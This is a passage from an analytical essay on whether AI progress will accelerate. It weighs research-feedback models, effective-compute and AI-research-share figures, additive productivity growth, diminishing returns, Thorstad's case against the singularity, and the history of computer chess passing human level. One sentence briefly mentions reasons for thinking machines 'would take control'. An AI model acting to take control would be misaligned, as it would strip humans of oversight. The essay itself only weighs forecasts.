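The recent slowdown does not refute the idea of a feedback. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that if new ideas get harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth at a constant percentage. Models of this kind are consistent with growth's failure to speed up since 1880, and they still predict an acceleration if output can once again produce more researchers. Roodman's date of 2047 depends on a feedback through population that has largely stopped, so it is a poor forecast for AI and less useful than the mechanism behind it.

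### The condition for self-acceleration

A short equation shows when such a feedback makes growth accelerate. Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort. The speed of improvement is

dA/dt = Rᵃ × A^(1−b)

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same equipment. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With constant effort, technology improves by a constant percentage each year if b is 0, and by a constant amount each year (linear growth) if b is 1.

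Now suppose that AI does the research, and that research effort rises in proportion to A. This might happen if better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Replacing R with A gives dA/dt proportional to A^(1+a−b), and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(a−b). The growth rate therefore rises only if a is greater than b. In Ord's equation, where the speed of improvement is kAʳ, the equivalent condition is that r is greater than 1.

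The table shows this for the earlier example, a technology that starts at 100 and at first grows by 2 percent a year, with a = 1.

| b | Growth rate after A doubles | Reaches 200 | Reaches 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as high | year 25 | about year 38 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | about year 29 | year 50 |
| 1 | unchanged | about year 35 | about year 69 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as high | about year 41 | year 100 |
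| 2 | 0.5 times as high | year 50 | year 150 |

If human level is 200, the machines pass it in every row, and the dates are at most 25 years apart. The dates when they reach 400 differ by more than a century between the first row and the last. So the strength of the feedback has a moderate effect on when machines pass humans and a very large effect on how fast their lead grows afterward.

Research effort may rise more slowly than A while people still do much of the work. Suppose that effort depends one quarter on AI and three quarters on a fixed number of people, so that R is proportional to A^¼. Growth then accelerates only if a/4 is greater than b. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, doubling A cuts the growth rate to 0.84 times its previous value. If AI did all the research, the same doubling would raise the growth rate to 1.41 times its previous value. The feedback can therefore be too weak to accelerate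 growth at first and become strong enough as AI does more of the research, without any change in how hard the problems are.

Faster progress in a single year is not yet evidence that technology is speeding up its own progress, because the speed-up may be a one-off. A laboratory that suddenly doubles its research effort will make faster progress, but if its effort then stays at that level and improvements keep getting harder to find, its progress will slow again.

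### AI research in late 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a paper by fourteen researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind. It estimates that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing for the same money, spending on computing grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give roughly tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for the efficiency of the software. Growth by a constant factor of ten is extremely fast, but it is still ordinary exponential growth. Much of it also comes from rising spending, as in Kurzweil's model. Ten more years at 2.5 times a year would multiply spending more than 9,000 times.

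Tenfold growth in effective compute also doesn't necessarily mean tenfold growth in ability. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability rises in proportion to compute or whether each equal step in ability takes many times more compute than the last. In the second case, ability could grow linearly while compute grew exponentially.

The figures on how much research AI already does come mostly from the companies that sell it. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent figure. Despite the increase, the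 company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI development.

These findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74 percent at their old speed, research would take 74 percent as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to take over half the work, and a tenfold speed-up would require 90 percent. This estimate is crude, because supervision takes time and AI may also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. Still, it shows that the share of work done by AI can rise very quickly for a while without much visible change in the pace of research. Research could also have sped up without doubling its pace.

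Cunningham and co-authors examined the feedback loops in September 2026 and judged them "not currently strong enough". But the loops could strengthen as AI does a larger share of research.

How strong they could become depends on the returns to software research, the ratio of a to b. If effort and efficiency have each grown at a steady percentage, this ratio equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. The feedback accelerates growth if the ratio is above 1. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that software efficiency grows by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, and report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4 a year. If research effort grew at the same rate as this computing, the ratio would be between 0.8 and 1.3, a range that includes the threshold. If effort were instead measured by the number of researchers, and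 that number had grown by, say, 50 percent a year, even the lower estimate of efficiency growth would give a ratio of 2.7.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what limits AI research. If the limit is the number of good researchers, copies of an AI could remove it, and the higher ratio is the relevant one. If the limit is the number of large experiments that the available chips can run, a million more researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. It is hard to tell from past data which limit matters more, because laboratories hired people and bought chips at the same time.

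Even a ratio above 1 might not last. Genewein and colleagues note that friction usually turns hyperbolic growth into an S-curve, and that nobody knows when this would happen in AI research. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth could last long enough to matter, partly because he expects each improvement to be harder to find than the last.

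## The view that progress is additive, increasingly costly or bounded

Kurzweil and Good expect technological progress to speed up because each improvement helps people or machines make the next one. Some economists see no sign of this in productivity figures, where yearly gains have stayed about the same size for decades. Others find that each gain takes more research than the last, and the philosopher David Thorstad argues that fast growth must eventually run into limits. All three views give reasons to doubt an explosion, but they have quite different implications for the more modest claim that machines will one day surpass humans.

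### Productivity that grows by equal amounts

Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the amount of capital and labour does not explain. If a country's machines and working hours stay the same and its output still rises by 1 percent, its TFP has risen by 1 percent. Since the 1950s, nearly all theories of growth have assumed that TFP grows exponentially. In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2023) argues that it grows linearly.

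A country whose TFP has doubled should gain twice as much each year as before if growth is exponential, and the same amount if it is linear. Philippon sets American TFP at 1 in 1947 and finds that it rose by an average of 0.023 a year until 1990 and 0.027 a year from 1991 to 2019. The average level of TFP was about 60 percent higher in the later period, so under exponential growth the yearly gain should also have been about 60 percent higher, but it was only 17 percent higher.

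Additive growth also explains why American productivity growth has fallen from about 2.5 percent a year after the war to about 1 percent. An equal gain is a smaller percentage of a larger total, so Philippon thinks the lower rate doesn't mean that progress has slowed.

For each year after the war, he then used the data up to that year to make a linear forecast, in which TFP grows by a fixed amount each year, and an exponential one, in which it grows by a fixed percentage. Ten years ahead, the typical error was 4.7 percent of average TFP for the linear forecasts and 6.4 percent for the exponential ones. Twenty years ahead, the typical errors were 6.9 and 11.2 percent.

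Such a result could arise by chance even if growth were exponential, since a short stretch of exponential growth is nearly straight. To find out how often, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of exponential growth, each 73 years long and with as much random variation as the American data. The linear forecasts did slightly better in a quarter of them, but their advantage was as large as in the real data in only 2 percent, or 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow down. The 4 percent figure is the fairer comparison because American growth did slow down. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though still a possible one.

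Philippon also used figures for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. The linear forecasts had smaller errors in every country, and the errors of the exponential forecasts were 30 to 60 percent larger on average. The 22 countries other than the United States add less evidence than this suggests, because many of them were catching up with it after 1945, and percentage growth usually falls as a country catches up. Their growth was not always linear either, since the yearly gain in Japan and the euro area fell by more than half after 1990.

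Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeated the comparison with a stricter method. They let the trend drift from year to year in both models and used each to forecast the probabilities of different levels of American TFP ten years later. They scored each model by the probability it had given to the level that occurred. They started with 90 percent confidence in exponential growth and revised it according to the scores.

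Until about 1970, the scores hardly changed that starting point. Slow growth before the First World War made the linear and exponential models hard to tell apart, and neither could predict a large jump in the 1930s. The later data favoured the linear model so strongly that it has had nearly all the weight since the 1980s, apart from a dip in the 2000s. Its mean squared error was less than half that of the exponential model.

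Jones and his co-authors also examined the ten-year forecasts that American professional forecasters made between 1992 and 2022. These forecasts curved upward much less than exponential growth implies, and where they differed from the linear model, the linear model was more accurate.

Jones and colleagues say they can reject the strong curve of exponential growth but not a gentler one. Their evidence for China is ambiguous, because Chinese TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then rose at an increasing pace. In the older data, the linear model had smaller errors in 22 of the 23 countries. They name Ireland as the exception, but their table shows Greece. In the July 2026 version of the paper, they make their main claim for the United States, though they still report that the international figures are consistent with the linear model and not with the exponential one.

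### A line that keeps getting steeper

The yearly gain has changed over longer periods. To go back before 1890, Philippon estimated TFP from British income per person until 1930, and used American TFP after that. He had to assume that working hours per person and capital's share of income stayed constant, and he calls these assumptions "heroic". On this measure, the yearly gain jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The table sets TFP in 1930 at 100, and the percentages are calculated from his figures.

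| Period | Gain per year | TFP at the end | Average percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | none | 30 | none |
| 1650 to 1830 | 0.1 | about 50 | 0.3 percent |
| 1830 to 1930 | 0.5 | about 100 | 0.7 percent |
| 1930 to 2019 | 4.2 | about 470 | 1.7 percent |

Philippon links the jumps to technologies that many industries could use. The jump around 1930 came when factories and households adopted electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale, decades after their invention. The jump around 1650 is harder to explain because it came before the Industrial Revolution. People may have been working longer hours as cottage industries spread, which would have raised income per person without better technology.

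The main objection to his view is that the percentage growth rate, shown in the last column, rose from each period to the next, so TFP grew faster than exponentially over nearly four centuries. Growth that is linear between jumps, with larger gains after each jump, can look much like the accelerating growth in Kremer's and Roodman's models.

A line that may bend also has an advantage over a plain exponential curve in any statistical comparison. With one bend, it has four numbers that can be adjusted to fit the data (the starting level, the two slopes and the date of the bend), while the curve has only two. Jones and colleagues partly address this by allowing the exponential model two changes of trend and the linear model only one, and the linear model still does better. But they used American data from 1890 onward, which contain only one of the three jumps, so the test can't show what happens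 over centuries.

The bigger problem for forecasting is that Philippon has no way to predict when the next jump will come or how large it will be. Extending the previous century's linear trend from 1930 would have predicted a TFP of about 140 for 2019, and extending its percentage growth rate would have predicted about 185. The actual figure was about 470.

TFP is also a poor measure of what machines can do. It is what remains after economists subtract the contributions of capital and labour, so it includes any errors in measuring them. It also covers the whole economy, most of which is not the latest machines. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. American TFP rose by roughly three quarters between 1972 and 2019.

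In a preliminary study, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that in important sectors of the American economy, the productivity of capital has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general efficiency combined. They think the main benefit of automation is that rapidly improving machines take over tasks from slowly improving workers. A steady trend for the whole economy could therefore hide the difference between machines and people that the argument about dominance relies on.

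If machine ability grew linearly, machines would still pass humans, but it could take much longer. Suppose a technology starts at 100 and must reach 1,000. Growing exponentially at 2 percent a year, it would take about 116 years. Growing linearly by 2 points a year, it would take 450. But a single jump in the yearly gain could remove this delay. If the gain rose ninefold in year 50, about as much as it did around 1930, the technology would reach 1,000 in year 94, earlier than with exponential growth.

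### Equal gains that cost more and more

A trend can stay steady while the effort behind it grows rapidly. Thorstad reports an example involving computer chips from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, but research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research produces, fell eighteen-fold. The industry compensated by putting about eighteen times as much research into chips, an increase of about 7 percent a year for 43 years. If productivity fell equally fast for another 43 years, keeping the same pace would require more than 300 times the research effort of 1971.

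Thorstad gives two more examples. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Rich countries raised their agricultural research spending by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre dropped by 15 percent.

Whether research has become less productive can depend on whether gains are measured in percentages or absolute amounts. In a 2021 critique that Philippon cites, Alexey Guzey and co-authors object that Bloom and his co-authors' conclusion is sensitive to the measure. If 100 researchers improve a technology by the same amount every year, the percentage gain per researcher will have halved by the time the technology has doubled, although each researcher contributes as much as before. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip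 took more research than the last but also added far more transistors, so the number added per researcher rose more than a hundred-thousand-fold.

For the economy as a whole, the fall in research productivity is harder to attribute to the choice of units. Measured research effort has grown a great deal since the war, while the yearly gain in American TFP has hardly changed, so each unit of research adds less than it used to, even in absolute terms. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model doesn't explain this.

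Performance gains from computing power also become harder to achieve. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five fields, computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to grow roughly linearly.

The computing power of the US weather agency grew almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. From 1972 to 2017, the average error in its temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by about a third of a degree.

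More detailed weather forecasts need much more computing, partly because of how computers make them. They divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how the air in each block affects its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of the blocks makes eight times as many blocks, each needing its own calculations. Small errors in the starting measurements can also grow into large ones, so forecasters run the model many times with slightly different starting values, which can multiply the computing by another 50 to 100.

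For oil exploration, Thompson and colleagues studied the offshore wells that BP drilled in unexplored areas. They estimate that ten times as much computing raised the share of wells that struck oil by 43 percentage points, but that with computing held constant, the share fell by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing power grew by about 70 percent a year, which would add only about 10 points a year, so on these estimates its success rate should have fallen. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four oil companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its figures looked unreliable. The weather figures are much better evidence, and the protein-folding figures are the weakest, with only five data points.

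Both computing power and performance have risen over time, so a correlation alone can't show that one caused the other. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers have tested the effect directly. For instance, the weather agency runs a calculation for longer than it normally could and checks whether the forecast improves. But researchers can't use the records to fully separate the effect of faster computers from the effect of the better methods people developed to use them.

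The straight-line relationship can't continue indefinitely either. If the error in the three-day forecast kept falling by a third of a degree for each tenfold increase, it would reach zero after nine more increases, which is impossible for a system as irregular as the weather. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a version in which the error shrinks by about 8 percent for each tenfold increase. This version fits almost as well, and its error never reaches zero, but each increase reduces the error by less than the one before.

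Progress continued in these fields despite rising costs because computing became cheaper at the same time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed budget buys ten times as much after about seven years. If the price stops falling, an agency that spends $10 million a year on computing must spend $100 million for the next third of a degree and $1 billion for the one after that.

Whether machines reach human level then depends on continued funding. If they are five tenfold steps away, they need 100,000 times the present computing power, and steady past gains don't guarantee that anyone will buy it. Investors might stop when the next step costs more than it is worth. But an offshore well costs about $650 million on average, so an oil company can afford a lot of computing for slightly better odds of success. Harris expects people to keep paying for machine intelligence because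 it is so valuable. He could still be right if costs rise, provided that the value of machine intelligence rises too or cheaper methods appear.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He argues that the growth needed to leave humans far behind is unlikely to last. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, so he is not trying to refute the argument from steady progress.

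Thorstad begins by arguing that claims of explosive growth in intelligence are extraordinary and require extraordinary evidence, so a few suggestive considerations are not enough. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Even ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. It is fair to ask Bostrom for extraordinary evidence, but an argument that assumes only steady progress doesn't depend on explosive growth.

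Thorstad next compares research to fishing in a pond. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and once they are gone each catch takes longer. Research on AI should become harder in the same way. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove the difficulty, because the remaining problems are themselves harder. He accepts that machines could cope better with the growing amount a researcher has to know. But he expects even a small increase in difficulty to become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

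A single slow step can also hold back progress, much as the work that people still do limits how far AI can speed up research. Even with better software, progress may have to wait for people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. An intelligence explosion would require machines to overcome all such bottlenecks at about the same time. These bottlenecks limit the speed of improvement but wouldn't necessarily end it, since a slow step can still be completed.

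Thorstad's argument from physics comes closest to a claim that growth has a hard limit. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and packing more of them together makes chips harder to cool. New chip factories already cost billions of dollars. Engineers may get around any one of these obstacles, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they look for a solution, and perhaps afterward too.

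Finally, he draws on the findings of Thompson and colleagues to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He adds that if intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Anyone who believes it did has to explain what that number means, and why a machine with a thousand times human intelligence would have extraordinary powers. If intelligence rises by only a fixed amount each time computing power doubles, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

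Thorstad uses these points against Chalmers, who argues that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, who was not enormously more able than an average person but helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence of what would happen after many rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same. The second objection is particularly strong because the feedback depends on how good machines are at AI research, regardless of their general intelligence.

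### How acceleration can survive diminishing returns

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reply to critics such as Thorstad by distinguishing a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. The strong version needs the kind of growth that Thorstad disputes. The weak version requires only a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, and they argue that it is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, defends a similar position, calling the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but accepting as credible that self-improvement could make AI systems dangerously more capable in a short time.

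This seems a good reply to much of Thorstad's case. If machines became ten times better at research in two years and then hit a bottleneck, there would be no explosion in his sense, but people would still have very little time to adapt. His arguments about physical limits and many rounds of improvement would not rule this out. But the weak version drops the claim that machines will become enormously more intelligent than humans, and with it the most dramatic reasons for thinking that they would take control.

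Davidson and Kirk-Giannini also defend the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when it would hold. The equation for self-acceleration implies that hyperbolic growth can continue despite diminishing returns if the amount of research grows faster than its difficulty. If doubling AI ability also doubles the research AI does, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work, it still takes only 0.7 times as long. Thorstad himself notes that Davidson's and Roodman's earlier models already include diminishing returns.

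The record of computer chips supports Thorstad on this point less than it first appears to. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip, so each doubling needed only about 14 percent more research than the one before. If the chips had done the research themselves, and twice the transistors had produced twice the research, each doubling would have taken a little over half as long as the last. But people did the research, and their number did not double with every generation of chips.

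Thorstad could answer that twice the transistors would not produce twice the research, because ability grows more slowly than computing power. But a laboratory can also use extra computing power to run more copies of an AI researcher, without making any of them more intelligent. The disagreement is then about how much the copies would add. They would share the same blind spots, while scientists often make progress by disagreeing. However, a company that hires more and more people has to accept less able ones, whereas it could copy its best AI researcher as often as its chips allow. The copies could also specialise in different subjects. Doubling their number would probably add a lot of useful research at first and less later, and nobody yet knows at what point the gains would start to shrink.

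### Where a ceiling would have to be

Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and rising costs can all delay machines' progress without limiting how capable they can eventually become. Machines would stay below humans permanently only if their abilities had a ceiling below human level. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect physical limits somewhere, but he doesn't try to show that they lie below human level.

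Physics alone is unlikely to impose a ceiling below human ability, because the human brain is a physical system. Such a ceiling would have to come from the machines themselves, such as the materials or methods people use to build them. Engineers might be unable to make chips as efficient as neurons, or a training method might stop working before machines learned to plan over several years. Either limit would be an obstacle to the argument from steady progress, although a different material or method might remove it.

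In some fields, results already show that ability is not limited to the human level. Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero a Go rating of 5,135, against about 3,800 for the best human player. If Go programs ever stop improving, they will do so at a level well above any person. There is no comparable evidence for or against such a limit in work that nobody has learned to score, such as governing a country.

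## Computer chess, where a steady trend passed human level

Chess is the clearest test of the argument from steady progress. Chess officials had a rating scale for human players before programs played well. Programs then gained points on that scale at a fairly even pace for decades, passed the best human players, and kept improving. Steady progress can therefore be enough to overtake people, but in chess it took decades, and the overtaking is hard to date even though everyone accepts the same scale.

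### What a difference in rating means

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American chess master, designed his rating system to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, so an expected score of 64 percent could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in a hundred games, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

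| Difference in rating | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 100 | 64 percent | 36 percent |
| 200 | 76 percent | 24 percent |
| 382 | 90 percent | 10 percent |
| 800 | 99 percent | 1 percent |

Only differences matter in this formula. If officials added 1,000 points to everybody's rating, the predictions would stay the same.

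The expected score follows an S-curve, so equal rating gains have very different effects on results. Suppose a program starts 1,000 points below a grandmaster and gains 50 points a year.

| Year | Program's rating compared with the grandmaster's | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 below | 0.3 percent |
| 8 | 600 below | 3 percent |
| 12 | 400 below | 9 percent |
| 16 | 200 below | 24 percent |
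| 20 | equal | 50 percent |
| 24 | 200 above | 76 percent |
| 28 | 400 above | 91 percent |

In the first eight years, the program's expected score rises by less than 3 percentage points. In the eight years around the point where it equals its human opponent, the score rises by 52 points, although the program is improving no faster. A grandmaster who judged the program only by its results would see almost no progress for a decade and then lose their advantage in less than another decade.

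### The record from 1984 to 2023

The best long record of chess programs' strength comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose members played programs against one another in thousands of games at tournament speed. In 2000 they calibrated the ratings using games between programs and people. The top program's rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3573 in 2020, an average of 54 points a year.

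| Period | Top rating at the start | Top rating at the end | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1990 | 1631 | 2138 | 85 |
| 1990 to 2000 | 2138 | 2607 | 47 |
| 2000 to 2010 | 2607 | 3227 | 62 |
| 2010 to 2020 | 3227 | 3573 | 35 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 3573 | 3586 | 4 |

*Historic trends in chess AI*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, looks for sudden jumps in this record up to 2018 and finds none equal to ten years of ordinary progress. The largest came in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points and put the list about four years ahead of its trend. The testers had started using faster computers, which seem to have added about 120 points to the average program, and a much stronger program, Rybka 3, appeared at the same time. The top rating then hardly moved for five years, so anyone looking at the list in 2013 could reasonably have thought that progress was over, although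 the line is straight over thirty years.

Faster computers explain only part of the trend. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, estimates that each doubling of computing power adds 30 to 60 points. If computing power doubled every 18 months, that is 20 to 40 points a year, and better software has to account for the rest. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, cites an experiment in which a program on a smartphone easily beat one that was ten years older and ran on hardware fifty times as fast.

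### The matches around the crossing

In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the strongest program of the day 3½–1½. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to the computer Deep Thought. Its successor at IBM, Deep Blue, played the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

| Year | Machine side | Human side | Machines' score first |
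|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 2–4 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 3½–2½ |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Garry Kasparov | 3–3 |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz | Garry Kasparov | 2–2 |
| 2004 | Three programs | Three grandmasters | 8½–3½ |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5½–½ |
| 2005 | Three programs | Three former world champions | 8–4 |
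| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–2 |

People usually date the crossing to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match of only six games. Regan points out that the US Chess Federation treats a rating based on 25 or fewer games as provisional, and that no version of any program played more than about a dozen tournament games against people. He therefore estimated ratings from the quality of the moves. Deep Blue played at about 2915 when it lost in 1996 and 2850 when it won in 1997, while Kasparov played at about 2600 in both matches, far below his official rating. The margins of error are around 200 points or more. The method also compares each move with the choices of the chess program Rybka 3, so it may favour players that choose moves as programs do. Still, the estimates do not suggest that Deep Blue won the second match because it had become stronger.

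Deep Blue was also a specialised machine that examined 200 million positions a second. The programs that drew in 2002 and 2003 ran on computers anyone could buy, and from 2004 programs won clearly. Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz in November 2005 is the last known win by a person against a top program under normal tournament conditions. In 2009 a mobile phone that examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10.

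Shortly before computers passed human level, specialists still disagreed about how much deeper search would improve chess programs. Regan quotes two papers from 1990. In one, the computer scientist Hans Berliner and his colleagues concluded that searching further ahead, without more chess knowledge, would not produce a world-class program "in any foreseeable time". In the other, the builders of Deep Thought expected deeper search to take their machine to a rating of 3400. Deep Blue ended up between the two forecasts. Both groups had experimental data and were working on the same kind of machine, so the steadiness of the trend was not obvious to the people producing it.

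### Whether grandmasters lost their lead in ten years

Jones uses chess as his second example of steady progress with a sudden result. He says that in 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and that ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 percent.

Jones's own figure of 50 points a year does not give that result. An expected score of 90 percent requires a lead of 382 points, so falling from 90 percent to 10 percent takes a swing of 764 points, or about 15 years. In ten years, a grandmaster's expected score would fall from 81 percent to 19 percent. Jones also refers to winning games, not to expected score, and because strong players often draw, winning 90 percent of games outright would require an even larger lead.

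The starting date is wrong as well. In July 2000 the program Deep Junior played nine strong grandmasters in Dortmund and scored 4½ out of 9. The SSDF ratings show roughly when programs reached the minimum level for the grandmaster title and the level of a world champion.

| Player's rating | Expects 90 percent | Expects 50 percent | Expects 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 | about 1990 | about 1999 | 2006 |
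| 2800 | 1997 | 2004 | 2008 |

An ordinary grandmaster therefore went from nearly always winning to nearly always losing over about 16 years. For the best players, the change took about 11 years, close to Jones's ten, mainly because of the jump in 2008. These dates are for programs on ordinary computers, and a machine like Deep Blue reached each level earlier. Chess players had more warning than Jones suggests, but his broader point still holds, because the ratings rose for decades while most of the change in results happened in a much shorter period.

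### Exponential inputs and linear output

In January 2018 Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, used the chess record to argue against the theory of an intelligence explosion. Computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially for over thirty years, but ratings had grown only linearly. (Thompson and co-authors later found the same pattern for computing power in chess and four other fields.) Felten then supposes that designing machines is like playing chess, so that a machine's design skill rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would then improve its successors only three times as fast as a machine with an intelligence of 10. In this model, intelligence after a long time T grows roughly in proportion to T × log T, barely faster than linear growth.

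Readers objected that the straight line depended on the scale, and Felten agreed that the same record can be made exponential. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, he defines an alternative rating, "ExpElo", by exponentiating the ordinary one. If X is 10^(rating/400), player A's expected score against player B is X_A / (X_A + X_B), exactly as Elo's formula predicts. A gain of 50 Elo points multiplies X by 1.33, so a steady gain of 50 points a year becomes growth in X of about 33 percent a year. From 1984 to 2020, the top program's X rose about 72,000-fold.

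Felten prefers the ordinary scale because chess officials chose it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. These reasons show that the scale is familiar, but not that 200 points represent the same amount of skill at 1000 as at 3000. X also has a plain meaning, since the ratio of two players' values gives the ratio of the points they should score against each other. One reader, Sami Liedes, argued that results only put players in order, so any number attached to the order is arbitrary. Felten called this "arguably correct for chess", though he thinks some other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program misidentifies.

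The choice of scale does not affect the date at which programs passed people. Felten's argument about the intelligence explosion is more open to challenge, because it depends on how much a better machine speeds up the next improvement. Chess ratings do not measure that on either scale, since chess programs were not doing the research that produced their successors. Felten is careful to say only that he finds similar diminishing returns in machine design "very plausible".

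### The forecast of a ceiling near 3600

Felten also predicted that the line would soon end. Every chess position has a best possible outcome, so nobody can play better than perfectly. He imagines a player who makes a mistake on 1 percent of moves in games of fifty moves, or one mistake every two games on average. If half the player's games contain no mistake and end level against a perfect opponent, the player scores at least 25 percent, which puts the perfect opponent less than 200 points higher. (The estimate is cautious, because some games would contain two mistakes and about 60 percent would contain none.)

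In Regan's more general version, if a program can draw a certain share of its games against any opponent, no opponent can ever be rated far above it. A program that draws 80 percent and loses the rest scores 40 percent, so a perfect player's rating would be only about 70 points higher. Felten used an estimate from Regan's research that perfect play would have a rating of about 3600. The best programs in 2018 were rated roughly 3400 to 3500 and were gaining 50 points a year, so he expected their ratings to level off within a few years.

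The top rating on the SSDF list rose from 3502 in 2018 to 3573 in 2020, but had reached only 3586 by 2023, when the list closed. The top rating had also stalled between 2008 and 2013 before rising again, so three nearly flat years are not enough to identify a ceiling.

Later ratings are harder to use. Pohl (2026), who tests versions of the free program Stockfish, rates the September 2026 version at 3905. That number does not refute the forecast, because Pohl sets the scale arbitrarily and says there are no "realistic" Elo numbers for programs so far above people. Ratings for the same program can also differ widely between lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports 4093 for Stockfish 18 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with altered starting positions.

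Differences within a single list are more informative. On Pohl's list, Stockfish gained 94 rating points between June 2023 and September 2026, or about 30 a year, and the newer version took 63 percent of the points in a 3,000-game match against the older one. The programs play each opening in pairs of games, and if they swap sides, a perfect player would take at least half the points from each pair. The 2023 version took only 37 percent overall, so it did not play perfectly.

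But Pohl uses openings chosen to reduce the number of draws. These openings favour White, who won all but 41 of the 14,284 games that had a winner. Even so, 63 percent of the games on the list ended in draws. A small improvement would be harder to detect from the normal starting position, which nearly all experts believe is a draw. Nobody can check directly how close the programs are to perfect play with all the pieces on the board, because complete tables of perfect play exist only for positions with up to seven pieces. The evidence supports Felten's forecast that ratings would flatten in ordinary tests, but the programs were still improving eight years later.

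If the ceiling is roughly 3600, it is more than 700 points above the highest rating any person has achieved. Against a player at that ceiling, the best human could expect about three draws in a hundred games and no wins. So chess does have a limit, but it is far too high to have kept computers from overtaking human players.

### How long programs stayed within the human range

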